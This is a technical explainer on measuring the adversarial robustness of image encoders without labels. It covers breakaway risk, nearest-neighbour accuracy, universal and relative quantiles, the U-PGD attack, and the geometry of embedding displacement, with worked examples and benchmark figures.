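# Measuring the adversarial robustness of learned representations without labels: breakaway risk, nearest-neighbour accuracy, overlap risk and adversarial margin

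## Encoders, embeddings and attacks that need no labels

An encoder is a trained function that turns an input, here usually an image, into a vector of numbers called an embedding, or representation. A useful encoder places images with similar content close together. An encoder is adversarially robust if its embeddings move little when somebody deliberately makes a small change to the image. Researchers usually measure robustness with labels, by checking whether a classifier built on the encoder still gives the right answer after the change. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (October 2022), Petrov and Kwiatkowska proposed measuring robustness from the embeddings alone.

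Four measures assess an encoder's robustness without labels. Breakaway risk is the probability that an attacked image ends up closer, in embedding space, to a random other image than to its own original. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images whose nearest clean embedding is that of their own original. For two images attacked towards each other, overlap risk measures whether one can be mistaken for the other, and adversarial margin measures by how much.

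### Why people reuse encoders

Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so most people who need one download it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes this as common practice. Many public encoders come from self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. A contrastive method, for example, makes two altered copies of each photograph, perhaps with different crops or colours, and adjusts the encoder until the two copies land close together and copies of different photographs land far apart. Because the training doesn't use a list of classes, the same encoder can later be used to classify animals, outline objects or search a photo library.

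A user can adapt the encoder to a task by fine-tuning all its layers. Training a linear probe takes less compute, because the user freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on top of it, with labels. For each class $c$, the probe computes a score $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$ from the embedding $f(x)$, and it returns the class with the highest score. Researchers also use linear probes to evaluate encoders, because such a simple classifier can do well only if the embeddings already separate the classes.

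### Robustness measured with labels

The usual robustness test also starts from a linear probe. The tester changes each labelled image within a small limit to push the probe towards a wrong answer, then counts how many images the probe still classifies correctly.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all frozen, on several tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, attacks cut the accuracy of the self-supervised encoder MoCo v3 from 74.6% to 40.5%, and that of the supervised encoder from 76.1% to 34.5%. When the task was detecting people in photographs, MoCo v3's score fell from 87.3 to 18.5 and the supervised encoder's from 86.1 to 18.0, so MoCo v3's lead under attack was only 0.5 points, compared with 6 on ImageNet. SwAV, another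 self-supervised encoder, ranked seventh of the eight on attacked ImageNet images but third on detection. These rankings do not reflect the encoders alone, because the attacks and the added layers also changed with the task. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that task-specific components may override the encoder's robustness.

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, had already objected to this kind of test. Accuracy under attack depends on which attack the tester chooses, and measuring it requires labelled images even when the encoder was trained without labels. It also doesn't show whether the robustness comes from the encoder or from the linear classifier. Their own label-free method is for contrastive encoders. Petrov and Kwiatkowska wanted measures for any encoder whose gradients the tester can compute, and they also worried that labels can be incomplete,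 misleading or stereotyping and can carry those faults into the assessment.

In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) ran some attacks on the embeddings and others on the output of the finished task. They tested tasks beyond classification, such as segmentation and depth estimation.

### The impersonation threat

Attacks on embeddings matter because the encoder is often public when the rest of the system is not. Suppose a company downloads an open encoder and trains a classifier on its embeddings. An attacker can download the same encoder and compute its outputs and gradients, but has no access to the classifier. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's example, the attacker slightly changes a picture of a cat until its embedding is close to that of a chosen picture of a dog. A person still sees a cat, but the classifier receives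 only the embedding, so it is likely to label the picture a dog.

If the two embeddings were exactly equal, no classifier of any kind could tell the pictures apart, since it would receive the same input twice. Real attacks leave some distance between them, and then the outcome depends on the classifier. For a linear probe the condition is easy to derive. Let $t$ be the dog picture, $\hat{x}$ the altered cat picture, $a$ the class that the probe gives to $t$, and $\gamma_b$ the lead of class $a$ over another class $b$ in the scores for $t$. The altered picture is certain to receive class $a$ as well if, for every other class $b$,

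$$\|f(\hat{x}) - f(t)\|_2 < \frac{\gamma_b}{\|w_a - w_b\|_2}.$$

The attacker cannot compute the right-hand side without the private weights. But bringing the embeddings closer together helps the attacker whatever those weights are, so an attack on the encoder alone can work.

### From feature adversaries to unknown tasks

Attacks on embeddings are older than the four measures. Early adversarial images were designed to make a network predict the wrong class label. In November 2015, Sabour, Cao and colleagues targeted the network's inner layers instead, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took a source image and a "guide" image and searched for a version of the source whose internal representation was as close as possible to the guide's, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

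Sabour and colleagues tried this attack on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs with the classifier Caffenet. The network gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's class. On other networks, the altered image got the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases. The networks had been trained with labels, but the attack did not use them. Sabour and colleagues also divided the distance between altered image and guide by the distance between source and guide, a ratio that Petrov and Kwiatkowska later named the relative quantile. Even with changes of at most 5 out of 255, the ratio stayed above 0.8 in only 0.1% of pairs.

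Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, later assumed an attacker who has a public encoder but knows neither its training data nor the tasks that others will build on it. The attacker looks for a single perturbation or patch that causes wrong results on all kinds of images, without aiming for any particular answer.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a way to steer the attack towards a "threat image" that the attacker picks. The attacker trains a generator network to produce a separate perturbation for each picture. The generator's training loss is twice the distance between the embeddings of the altered picture and the threat image, plus the size of the visible change. An attack succeeds if the downstream classifier gives the altered picture the same class as the threat image.

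They tested ten encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 and the victim's task came from another dataset, STL-10, 93% of attacks succeeded on average. When the victim's task used a dataset of animal photographs, the average was 61%, and success rates for individual encoders ranged from 21% to 98%. So the attack, though called "downstream-agnostic", is more effective on some tasks and encoders than on others. Fine-tuning by the victim gave little protection. In a test with six encoders fine-tuned on STL-10, average success rates ranged from 84% to 100%.

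Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran targeted attacks on pre-trained encoders in 2022 and fooled classifiers that the attacks did not use. Lei and colleagues' claim to have made the first such attack is therefore too strong, but their generator and range of tasks are new.

The threat extends beyond images. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes attacks on private models built from public encoders of EEG recordings, which capture electrical activity in the brain. The attacker sends no queries to the private model but needs a small labelled set for the same task, so the attacks are not label-free.

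### The perturbation budget and the two kinds of attack

To measure any of this, one has to fix what counts as a small change. Petrov and Kwiatkowska treat an image as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any value. The permitted images form the $\varepsilon$-ball around the original $x$:

$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{\tilde{x} \in [0,1]^n : |\tilde{x}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

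Their main budget of 0.05 equals 12.75 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly more than Sabour and colleagues allowed. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change every value at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and many tiny changes in well-chosen directions can add up to a large change in the embedding.

The distance $d$ between two embeddings can be any function that is never negative and equals zero only when the embeddings are identical. The main results use ordinary Euclidean distance. An untargeted attack looks for the permitted image whose embedding lies farthest from the original's:

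$$\hat{x} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{x} \in B(x,\varepsilon)} d(f(x), f(\tilde{x})).$$

A targeted attack starts from $x$ and looks for the permitted image whose embedding lies closest to that of another image $t$:

$$\hat{x}^{\to t} \in \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x,\varepsilon)} d(f(t), f(\tilde{x})).$$

Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a general deep network, so both attacks are approximate searches.

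### U-FGSM and U-PGD, step by step

Petrov and Kwiatkowska adapted two standard attacks on classifiers by replacing the classification loss with embedding distance. The simpler one, the unsupervised fast gradient sign method (U-FGSM), takes a single step. It computes how the distance responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that helps the attack. An unchanged image is at distance zero from itself, where the gradient gives no direction, so the untargeted version first compares the image with a slightly noisy copy.

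Unsupervised projected gradient descent (U-PGD) repeats such steps, and it is the attack behind the benchmark figures. The untargeted version runs as follows:

1. Add to every pixel value a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the current embedding and the original embedding with respect to the pixel values, and keep only its signs.
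3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the budget: any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip to the range from 0 to 1 again, and go back to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

In symbols, let $D(z) = d(f(x), f(z))$ be the embedding distance between the original and an image $z$, and let $z_u$ be the attacked image after $u$ iterations. Then

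$$z_{u+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(\Pi(z_u + \alpha\, s_u)\big), \qquad s_u = \operatorname{sign} \nabla D(z_u),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. The targeted version measures the distance to $f(t)$ and has a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, since it should shrink that distance.

An invented two-pixel image illustrates the steps. The encoder is $f(x_1, x_2) = (3x_1, x_2)$, the original image is $(0.50, 0.98)$, the budget is 0.05 and the step size is 0.02. The random start is $(0.46, 0.99)$, at an embedding distance of 0.120 from the original. Lowering the first value and raising the second increases this distance, so the step moves to $(0.44, 1.01)$. Projection then raises the first value to 0.45, the lowest the budget allows, and clipping lowers the second to 1.00. The distance is now 0.151, and further iterations leave the image unchanged.

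The permitted image $(0.45, 0.93)$ lies farther away, at a distance of 0.158, but the attack missed it because the random start moved the second pixel in the wrong direction. U-PGD can therefore miss the largest possible movement, so a small movement under attack does not prove that an encoder is stable.

### The self-similarity assumption

All four measures treat certain distances as failures, so they rely on an assumption about where an attacked image should lie. Petrov and Kwiatkowska choose the budget small enough that a person would see no difference in content between the original and any permitted image. They argue that an attacked image should therefore stay closer to its original than to any other image, however similar, and call this the self-similarity assumption.

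The assumption that a perturbed image's embedding should stay closer to its original's embedding than to any other image's fails for near-duplicate photographs. Suppose two photographs $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel value, for example because one picture was saved twice with different compression. The image halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so it is a permitted perturbation of both. Its embedding would have to be closer to $f(x)$ than to $f(x')$ and also closer to $f(x')$ than to $f(x)$, which is impossible for any encoder. The assumption can therefore hold for a whole dataset only if no two different images in it lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. At a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that distance is about 25 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

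Two frames from a hand-held camera usually escape this contradiction. A shift of one pixel at a sharp edge between black and white changes some values by almost 1, far beyond the budget. But contrastive training rewards an encoder for ignoring such shifts, so the two embeddings may be very close. Suppose they lie 0.1 apart and an attack moves the first by 2. The attacked embedding is then between 1.9 and 2.1 away from the second, and which of the two frames is nearer is close to a matter of chance. If the second wins, the measures record a failure, though a task that treats both frames as the same scene loses nothing by it. (Exact copies cause no trouble, because they tie and the definitions count only strictly smaller distances.)

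Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that very similar pairs are rare in a varied dataset, and that nobody can define similarity between images without assuming a task. The first point is a good defence of breakaway risk, which averages over random pairs. It is a weaker defence of nearest-neighbour accuracy, where a single near-duplicate among thousands of images can decide the result. Removing near-duplicates before computing that measure would help.

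The assumption also depends on the budget being small enough. In the impersonation tests with a budget of 0.10, the attacked images for some of the more robust encoders had distortions that a human checker could notice. When a change is noticeable, it is less obvious that the embedding should not move.

### The 2022 benchmark

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied the measures to six self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all based on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The supervised network's embedding is the output of the layer before the final classification. An appendix adds two self-supervised transformer encoders, MAE and MoCo v3. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on unattacked ImageNet images.

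| Encoder | Training | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | with labels | 74.1% |
| MoCo v2 | contrastive | 67.4% |
| SimCLR v2 | contrastive | 67.2% |
| SimSiam | agreement between altered copies, with no contrasting images | 62.7% |
| AMDIM | shared information between views of an image | 62.3% |
| PixPro | agreement at the level of pixels | 58.0% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | contrastive, with extra contrasting images stripped of meaning | 49.7% |
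| MAE (appendix) | reconstruction of hidden parts of an image | 71.8% |
| MoCo v3 (appendix) | contrastive | 68.6% |

The encoders were ready-made and had been trained for different numbers of passes through the data: 100 for SimSiam, 200 for MoCo v2 and 400 for PixPro. A difference in robustness between two of them is therefore not necessarily due to the training method. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also made three versions each of MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 by adversarial fine-tuning, which added ten passes of training that included attacked images.

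The images for the label-free measures come from *PASS* (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021), a dataset with no pictures of people. It is varied enough to train good encoders. On 8 of 13 tests with frozen encoders, those trained on PASS did better than those trained on ImageNet or on a dataset of places.

The attacks on every encoder used the same 1,000 PASS images. The tests for breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy used untargeted U-PGD with a budget of 0.05, a step size of 0.001 and 25 iterations. Those for overlap risk and adversarial margin used targeted U-PGD on 1,000 pairs of images, with the same budget and step size but 10 iterations. These searches are short, since a pixel value can move at most 0.025 from its random starting point in 25 steps, which is half the budget, and at most 0.01 in 10 steps, which is a fifth of it (own calculation). The impersonation test used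 a separate set of cat and dog photographs, with a linear probe as the private classifier.

No later paper appears to use the four measures by name. Çağatan and colleagues instead report task scores before and after attack, and Lei and colleagues count how often a classifier returns the attacker's chosen class. The published values of the four measures are therefore for encoders from 2022 or earlier, under the attack settings given above.

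## How far an attacked embedding moves

The simplest way to score an encoder under an untargeted attack is to measure how far the embedding moved, its displacement:

$$d(f(x), f(\hat{x})) = \|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\|_2.$$

U-PGD and the embedding attack in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* both search for the permitted image with the largest displacement. The benchmark's attack takes 20 steps within a budget of 8/255. The size of the displacement limits the damage to later tasks. For example, a linear probe's score for class $c$ can change by at most $\|w_c\|_2$ times the displacement.

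### Why raw distances are not comparable

Multiplying every embedding by 10 makes all distances ten times larger, including the displacement under attack, but it doesn't make the encoder more fragile. A probe with its weights divided by 10 gives every image, clean or attacked, the same scores as before. A comparison of raw displacements would still make the rescaled encoder look ten times less robust.

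Real encoders differ in scale. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) studies MAE, an encoder trained by reconstruction, and reports lengths between 92.4 and 95.4 for embeddings of one photograph with random parts hidden. Other encoders rescale every embedding to length 1, so an attack can move an embedding by at most 2. The same displacement is only about 2% of the length of those MAE embeddings (own calculation).

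Rescaling embeddings to length 1 removes the difference in scale between encoders. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rescaling when measuring how six encoders respond to ordinary edits such as JPEG compression. But encoders can still differ in how widely they spread their rescaled embeddings. If two unrelated photographs typically lie 1.3 apart in one encoder and 0.3 apart in another, a displacement of 0.4 is modest in the first but larger than the typical distance between unrelated photographs in the second.

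A fair comparison therefore needs to measure displacement relative to the distances between clean images. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, divide the mean displacement by the median distance between clean embeddings. In their tests of small networks on handwritten digits, the median clean distance was 31.0 with ordinary training and 23.1 for networks of the same design trained on one kind of attacked image. The same raw displacement therefore gives a ratio about a third higher in the second group.

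### The universal quantile

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compare the displacement with the whole distribution of clean distances. The universal quantile is the share of random clean pairs that lie no farther apart than the attacked embedding lies from its original:

$$q(x) = \mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'), f(x'')) \le d(f(x), f(\hat{x}))\big].$$

They estimated this distribution from the almost 50 million distances between all pairs of 10,000 PASS images, and reported the median quantile of 1,000 attacked images. Lower values mean more robustness.

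If four clean images have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1, 4 and 6, the distances between the six pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If an attack moves an embedding by 2.5, the universal quantile is 2/6, or 33%, because two of the six distances are no larger than 2.5. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 makes the displacement 25 and the clean distances 10 to 60, so the quantile is still 33%.

A low quantile can still mean a large movement. At a quantile of 1%, an average image among 10,000 has about 100 others within the distance the attack covered (own calculation). The quantile does not measure whether the attacked embedding ends up near any of them.

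### The relative quantile

For targeted attacks, the natural yardstick is the distance that the attacker had to cover. The relative quantile, the ratio that Sabour and colleagues had already used, divides the distance left by the distance at the start:

$$\rho(x,t) = \frac{d(f(\hat{x}^{\to t}), f(t))}{d(f(x), f(t))}.$$

If the embedding of a cat picture starts at a distance of 8 from that of a dog picture and the attack reduces the distance to 2, the relative quantile is 25%. The measure is a ratio of two distances and involves no ranking, despite its name. A value of 100% means that the attack brought the embeddings no closer, and 0% means that they coincide, so higher values of this measure mean more robustness.

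With Euclidean distance, an attacked picture is certain to be closer to its target than to its own original whenever $\rho$ is below 50%. If $D$ is the distance between the original and the target before the attack, the attacked embedding is $\rho D$ from the target and, by the triangle inequality, at least $(1-\rho)D$ from its own original. After 50 steps at a budget of 0.05, the median relative quantiles of the seven ResNet-50 encoders ranged from 20.5% to 44.3%, so for each encoder at least half of the attacked pictures were closer to their target than to their own original (own calculation).

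### Untargeted scores run into a ceiling

The table gives Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results for untargeted U-PGD at a budget of 0.05. After 50 steps, the median relative quantiles still separated the encoders, but the median universal quantiles did not.

| Encoder | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPro | 14.35% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| SimCLR v2 | 43.65% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 46.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
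| MoCo v2 | 65.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| SimSiam | 72.55% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| MAE | 3.2% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| MoCo v3 | 91.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

After 5 steps, PixPro looks far more robust than the other six ResNet-50 encoders. SimCLR v2 ranks second among the seven at that point but sixth after 10 steps. After 50 steps, all nine encoders score 99.9%, which suggests that this was the highest value the procedure could report.

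A quantile near 100% means that a change too small for a person to notice can move an embedding farther than the distance between almost any two unrelated photographs. But the quantile doesn't show how much farther. In the example with four images, displacements of 8 and 80 both score 100%. Dividing them by the median clean distance of 3.5, as Ismalej and colleagues do, gives 2.3 and 22.9.

Scores can also be too low to distinguish encoders. The three adversarially fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2, trained with targeted attacks, untargeted attacks and attacks that raise the contrastive loss, all scored 0.00% after 5 and 10 steps at a budget of 0.05. Their scores differed only after 50 steps, at 75.35%, 30.35% and 3.4% respectively. Attacks long enough to distinguish these encoders are too long to distinguish the standard ones, so a tester needs results at several step counts.

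The 5-step attacks also miss the worst case by a wide margin, so their low scores don't show the furthest an embedding can move. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered PixPro's score after 5 steps from 14.35% to 11.25%, and the scores of SimSiam and MoCo with non-semantic negatives fell too. The true maximum cannot fall when the budget grows, because the larger budget permits every image that the smaller one does.

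The models' ranking can also depend on how distance is measured. Petrov and Kwiatkowska scored the same attacks by the largest change in any single coordinate of the embedding. On this measure, SimCLR v2 scored 64.2% and SimSiam 43.8% after 5 steps at a budget of 0.05, which reverses their order in the table.

### Cosine similarity needs a baseline too

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

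$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Petrov and Kwiatkowska reported it alongside Euclidean distance because some of the encoders, including MoCo v2, had been trained with it. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 does not change it, so it may seem to solve the problem of scale.

An attacked embedding can keep a high cosine similarity to the original and still move far relative to the distances between clean embeddings. After 10 steps at a budget of 0.10, MAE's median cosine between attacked and original embeddings was 0.94, but its median Euclidean displacement was larger than the distance between 99.9% of clean pairs (its universal quantile). Under the same attack, SimSiam's median cosine was only 0.08, yet its universal quantile was slightly lower, at 98.0%.

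This is probably because MAE gives all photographs embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. In a targeted attack with 5 steps and a budget of 0.05, MAE's attacked embeddings had a median cosine of 0.99 with their targets, although 80.6% of the distance remained. SimSiam's had a median cosine of 0.09, with 73.3% of the distance remaining. So a cosine of 0.94 may be low for MAE, even for two unrelated pictures.

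For example, suppose two clean images have the embeddings $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$, which lie 1 apart and have a cosine of 0.995. An attack moves the first embedding to $(10, 3)$. Its cosine with the original is still 0.958, but it has moved three times the distance between the two clean images. The large first coordinate, which all the embeddings share, keeps every cosine high.

The same problem occurs with text. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) notes that trained text encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so unrelated texts get a large positive cosine whose size depends on the encoder. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines near 0, typically within about 0.05 for an encoder with 384 coordinates.

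The remedy is to rank cosines against those of clean pairs, just as the universal quantile ranks distances. For unit-length embeddings this gives the same quantile as Euclidean distance, because $\|a-b\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so a smaller cosine means a larger distance. For other embeddings the results can differ, since an attack that changes only an embedding's length leaves its cosine with the original at 1.

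### Could the derivative replace the attack?

Running U-PGD on a thousand images takes many passes through the network. The encoder's derivative seems to offer a shortcut. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every embedding coordinate with respect to every pixel value, and for a small enough change $\delta$,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

If this approximation held throughout the budget, a tester could estimate displacements from the Jacobian at the original image alone.

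Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far it does hold. They took seven main encoders, including a supervised ResNet-50, DINOv2 and CLIP, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. For each photograph they drew 2,048 random directions $u$ and moved the image along them by 17 different amounts $\eta$. They then compared the actual movement of the embedding, $\Delta_\eta(u) = f(x+\eta u) - f(x)$, with the predicted movement $\eta J u$. The size ratio $r_\eta$ compares their squared lengths, averaged over directions, and $c_\eta$ is the average cosine between them:

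$$r_\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_u \|\Delta_\eta(u)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_u \|\eta J u\|_2^2}, \qquad c_\eta = \mathbb{E}_u \cos(\Delta_\eta(u), \eta J u).$$

Both equal 1 when the prediction is perfect. The departure scale is the smallest change at which either of them misses by more than a chosen tolerance, here 10%:

$$\eta^* = \inf\{\eta > 0 : r_\eta \notin [0.9,\, 1/0.9] \ \text{or}\ c_\eta < 0.9\}.$$

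They express it in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

The median departure scale along random directions ranged from 0.05 gray levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding an image to whole pixel values already introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's budget of 0.05 allows changes of 12.75 gray levels, which is 41 to 255 times these medians (own calculation). U-PGD's random start alone changes the image by about 7.4 gray levels (own calculation).

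The approximation fails even sooner along the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest movement. At a change of 1.17 gray levels, the squared length of the actual movement was at most 3.2% of the prediction. Along random directions, embeddings move farther than predicted at smaller changes and less far than predicted at larger ones, so a single correction factor would not correct the approximation.

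The derivative can also overstate the stability of encoders trained to resist attacks. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ResNet-50 networks trained on attacked images with increasing Euclidean budgets. As the budget grew, the squared movement predicted from the derivative for random directions shrank by a factor of about 1,700. But when images were changed by about 37 gray levels, the actual squared movement for the network with the largest budget reached 658 times the prediction. Most of the apparent gain in stability near the original image disappears at changes of that size.

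Derivatives are still useful for choosing a direction. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, changes every pixel value by 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient to raise a classifier's confidence. The confidence moved in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. A U-PGD step of 0.001 is similar in size, at about 0.26 gray levels, which supports recomputing the gradient after every step, as U-PGD does.

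### Where the embedding ends up

Even an accurate measurement of displacement shows only how far an embedding moved, not what lies near its new position. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the quantiles ignore local density, even though some regions of the embedding space hold many more images than others.

In the example with clean embeddings at 0, 1, 4 and 6, suppose one attack moves the image at 1 to 3.5 and another moves the image at 6 to 8.5. Both displacements are 2.5, and both have a universal quantile of 33%. The first attacked embedding is 0.5 away from the image at 4, so a nearest-neighbour lookup returns the wrong image. The second is still closest to its own original, because no other clean embedding is near 8.5.

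## Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy

Breakaway risk, the probability that an attacked image ends closer to a random other image than to its own original, takes into account what lies near the attacked embedding. For two images $x$ and $x'$ drawn at random from the same collection, Petrov and Kwiatkowska define it as

$$R = \mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\big],$$

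where $\hat{x}$ is the permitted image whose embedding lies farthest from $f(x)$.

In the earlier example with clean embeddings at 0, 1, 4 and 6, the attack from 1 to 3.5 ends up closer to one of the three other images (the one at 4) than to the original, so it contributes 1/3 to the average that gives the breakaway risk. The image at 6 is as far away as the original, and ties do not count. The attack from 6 to 8.5 has the same universal quantile but ends up closer to the original than to any other image, so it contributes 0.

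To estimate the risk, Petrov and Kwiatkowska attack a sample $D'$ of 1,000 PASS images and compare each attacked embedding with the clean embeddings of all the other images in PASS, the reference set $D$. For attacked image $i$, let $s_i$ be the share of the other reference images that lie closer to the attacked embedding than its original does. The estimate is the average of these shares:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{1000}}{1000}.$$

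Like the universal quantile, it does not depend on the scale of the embeddings.

Complete failure corresponds to a breakaway risk of about 50%, not 100%. If an attacked embedding contained no information about its original image, the original would be just another random image, and the embedding would be closer to the other image in the comparison half the time. A risk of 0% does not guarantee a useful encoder. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding has a risk of 0%, because all distances are zero and none is strictly smaller than another.

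### The half-distance condition

With Euclidean distance, there is a simple geometric test for breakaway. Let $\delta = f(\hat{x}) - f(x)$ be the displacement caused by the attack, and let $v = f(x') - f(x)$ be the step from the original to the other image. The attacked embedding is closer to $x'$ when

$$\|\delta - v\|_2^2 < \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Expanding the left side gives $\|\delta\|_2^2 - 2\,\delta \cdot v + \|v\|_2^2$. The term $\|\delta\|_2^2$ cancels, and dividing by $2\|v\|_2$ leaves

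$$\frac{\delta \cdot v}{\|v\|_2} > \frac{\|v\|_2}{2}.$$

The left side is the component of the displacement in the direction from $x$ to $x'$. Breakaway towards $x'$ therefore happens exactly when this component exceeds half the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Movement at right angles to that direction does not affect breakaway towards $x'$.

Suppose $x$ has the embedding $(0, 0)$ and $x'$ has the embedding $(6, 0)$, so half the distance between them is 3. An attack that moves the embedding of $x$ by $(4, 0)$ leaves it 4 from its original position and 2 from the embedding of $x'$, so it breaks away. An attack that moves it by $(0, 100)$ leaves it 100 from its original position and about 100.2 from the embedding of $x'$, so it does not break away, even though it moves 25 times as far.

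The condition also implies that breaking away is easiest towards images with nearby embeddings, because a smaller displacement in their direction is enough. If the displacement is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other embedding, no breakaway is possible.

Suppose the budget in the same example permits both movements, $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 100)$. The untargeted attack looks for the longest movement, so it chooses $(0, 100)$, which does not count as a breakaway. But the attacker could have chosen $(4, 0)$, which moves the embedding closer to that of $x'$ than to its own original position. Breakaway risk therefore describes the change that moves an embedding farthest, which is not necessarily the one most likely to cause confusion with another image. A low value does not rule out successful attacks that aim for such confusion.

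### Long movements and few breakaways

In the 2022 benchmark, attacks moved representations very far, but the encoders' breakaway risks were very low. After 30 attack steps, the median displacement for all seven ResNet-50 encoders had reached the 99.9% quantile of clean distances. Their breakaway risks, measured with 25 steps, ranged from 0.039% for SimCLR v2 to 0.414% for AMDIM.

The half-distance condition explains how both can be true. If $\theta$ is the angle between the displacement and the direction of $x'$, breakaway requires

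$$\cos\theta > \frac{\|v\|_2}{2\,\|\delta\|_2}.$$

The angle must be below 60 degrees when the displacement is as long as the distance to $x'$, and below about 76 degrees when it is twice as long. In two dimensions, a third of all directions lie within 60 degrees of any given one, so this requirement is easy to meet. It is much harder to meet in a space with many dimensions, because two random directions there are almost always close to perpendicular.

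The embedding layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 coordinates. In a space with that many dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, and it exceeds 0.07 for only one pair in 1,000. A displacement in a random direction would therefore have to be about seven times as long as the distance to a given image to have a 0.1% chance of breaking away towards that image (own calculation).

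Real embeddings do not use all their coordinates equally, so the true factor is probably smaller. In a space with 50 coordinates it would be about 1.2 (own calculation). The universal quantiles cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because they stop at 99.9% however far an embedding moves. U-PGD does not move embeddings in random directions either, but it maximises only the distance from the original. Moving towards other images has no added benefit, so directions that clean photographs hardly use work as well as any others.

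Breakaway risk can therefore be low even when an attack moves almost every embedding far outside the region where clean embeddings lie. Whether this matters depends on how a system handles embeddings that are far from all clean ones.

### Is an escape into empty space harmless?

A linear probe assigns a class to every embedding, including those far from its training data. In the example with $x$ at $(0, 0)$ and $x'$ at $(6, 0)$, suppose a probe computes the score $z_1 + 0.1 z_2 - 3$ for an embedding $(z_1, z_2)$ and predicts the class of $x'$ when the score is positive. It scores $x$ at $-3$ and $x'$ at $3$, so it classifies both correctly. After the attack moves the embedding of $x$ to $(0, 100)$, the score is $7$, so the probe assigns the attacked image to the class of $x'$, with a higher score than $x'$ itself, although no breakaway has occurred.

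*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that this problem also affects classifiers other than linear probes. It studies networks in which a tiny change to the input can move the embedding very far. In its model, the attacker can move an embedding any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace of few dimensions. Any classifier that must always answer then has at least one vulnerable class. For almost all examples of that class, a random direction leads to a region that the classifier assigns to another class with a probability of nearly one half or more.

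The proof relies on the fact that such a classifier must assign every point of the space to some class:

1. Draw a ball around the origin that is very large compared with the region where the data lie.
2. With two or more classes, at least one class fills no more than half of the ball. Take an example from that class.
3. Move the centre of the ball to the example. Because the ball is so large, its contents hardly change.
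4. Pick a random point in the ball. It belongs to another class with a probability of almost one half or more, and the line from the example to that point gives a random direction in which the attack succeeds.

Changing the boundary to protect one class enlarges that class's region and makes another class more vulnerable, so no choice of boundary avoids the problem, however well the encoder separates the classes on clean data.

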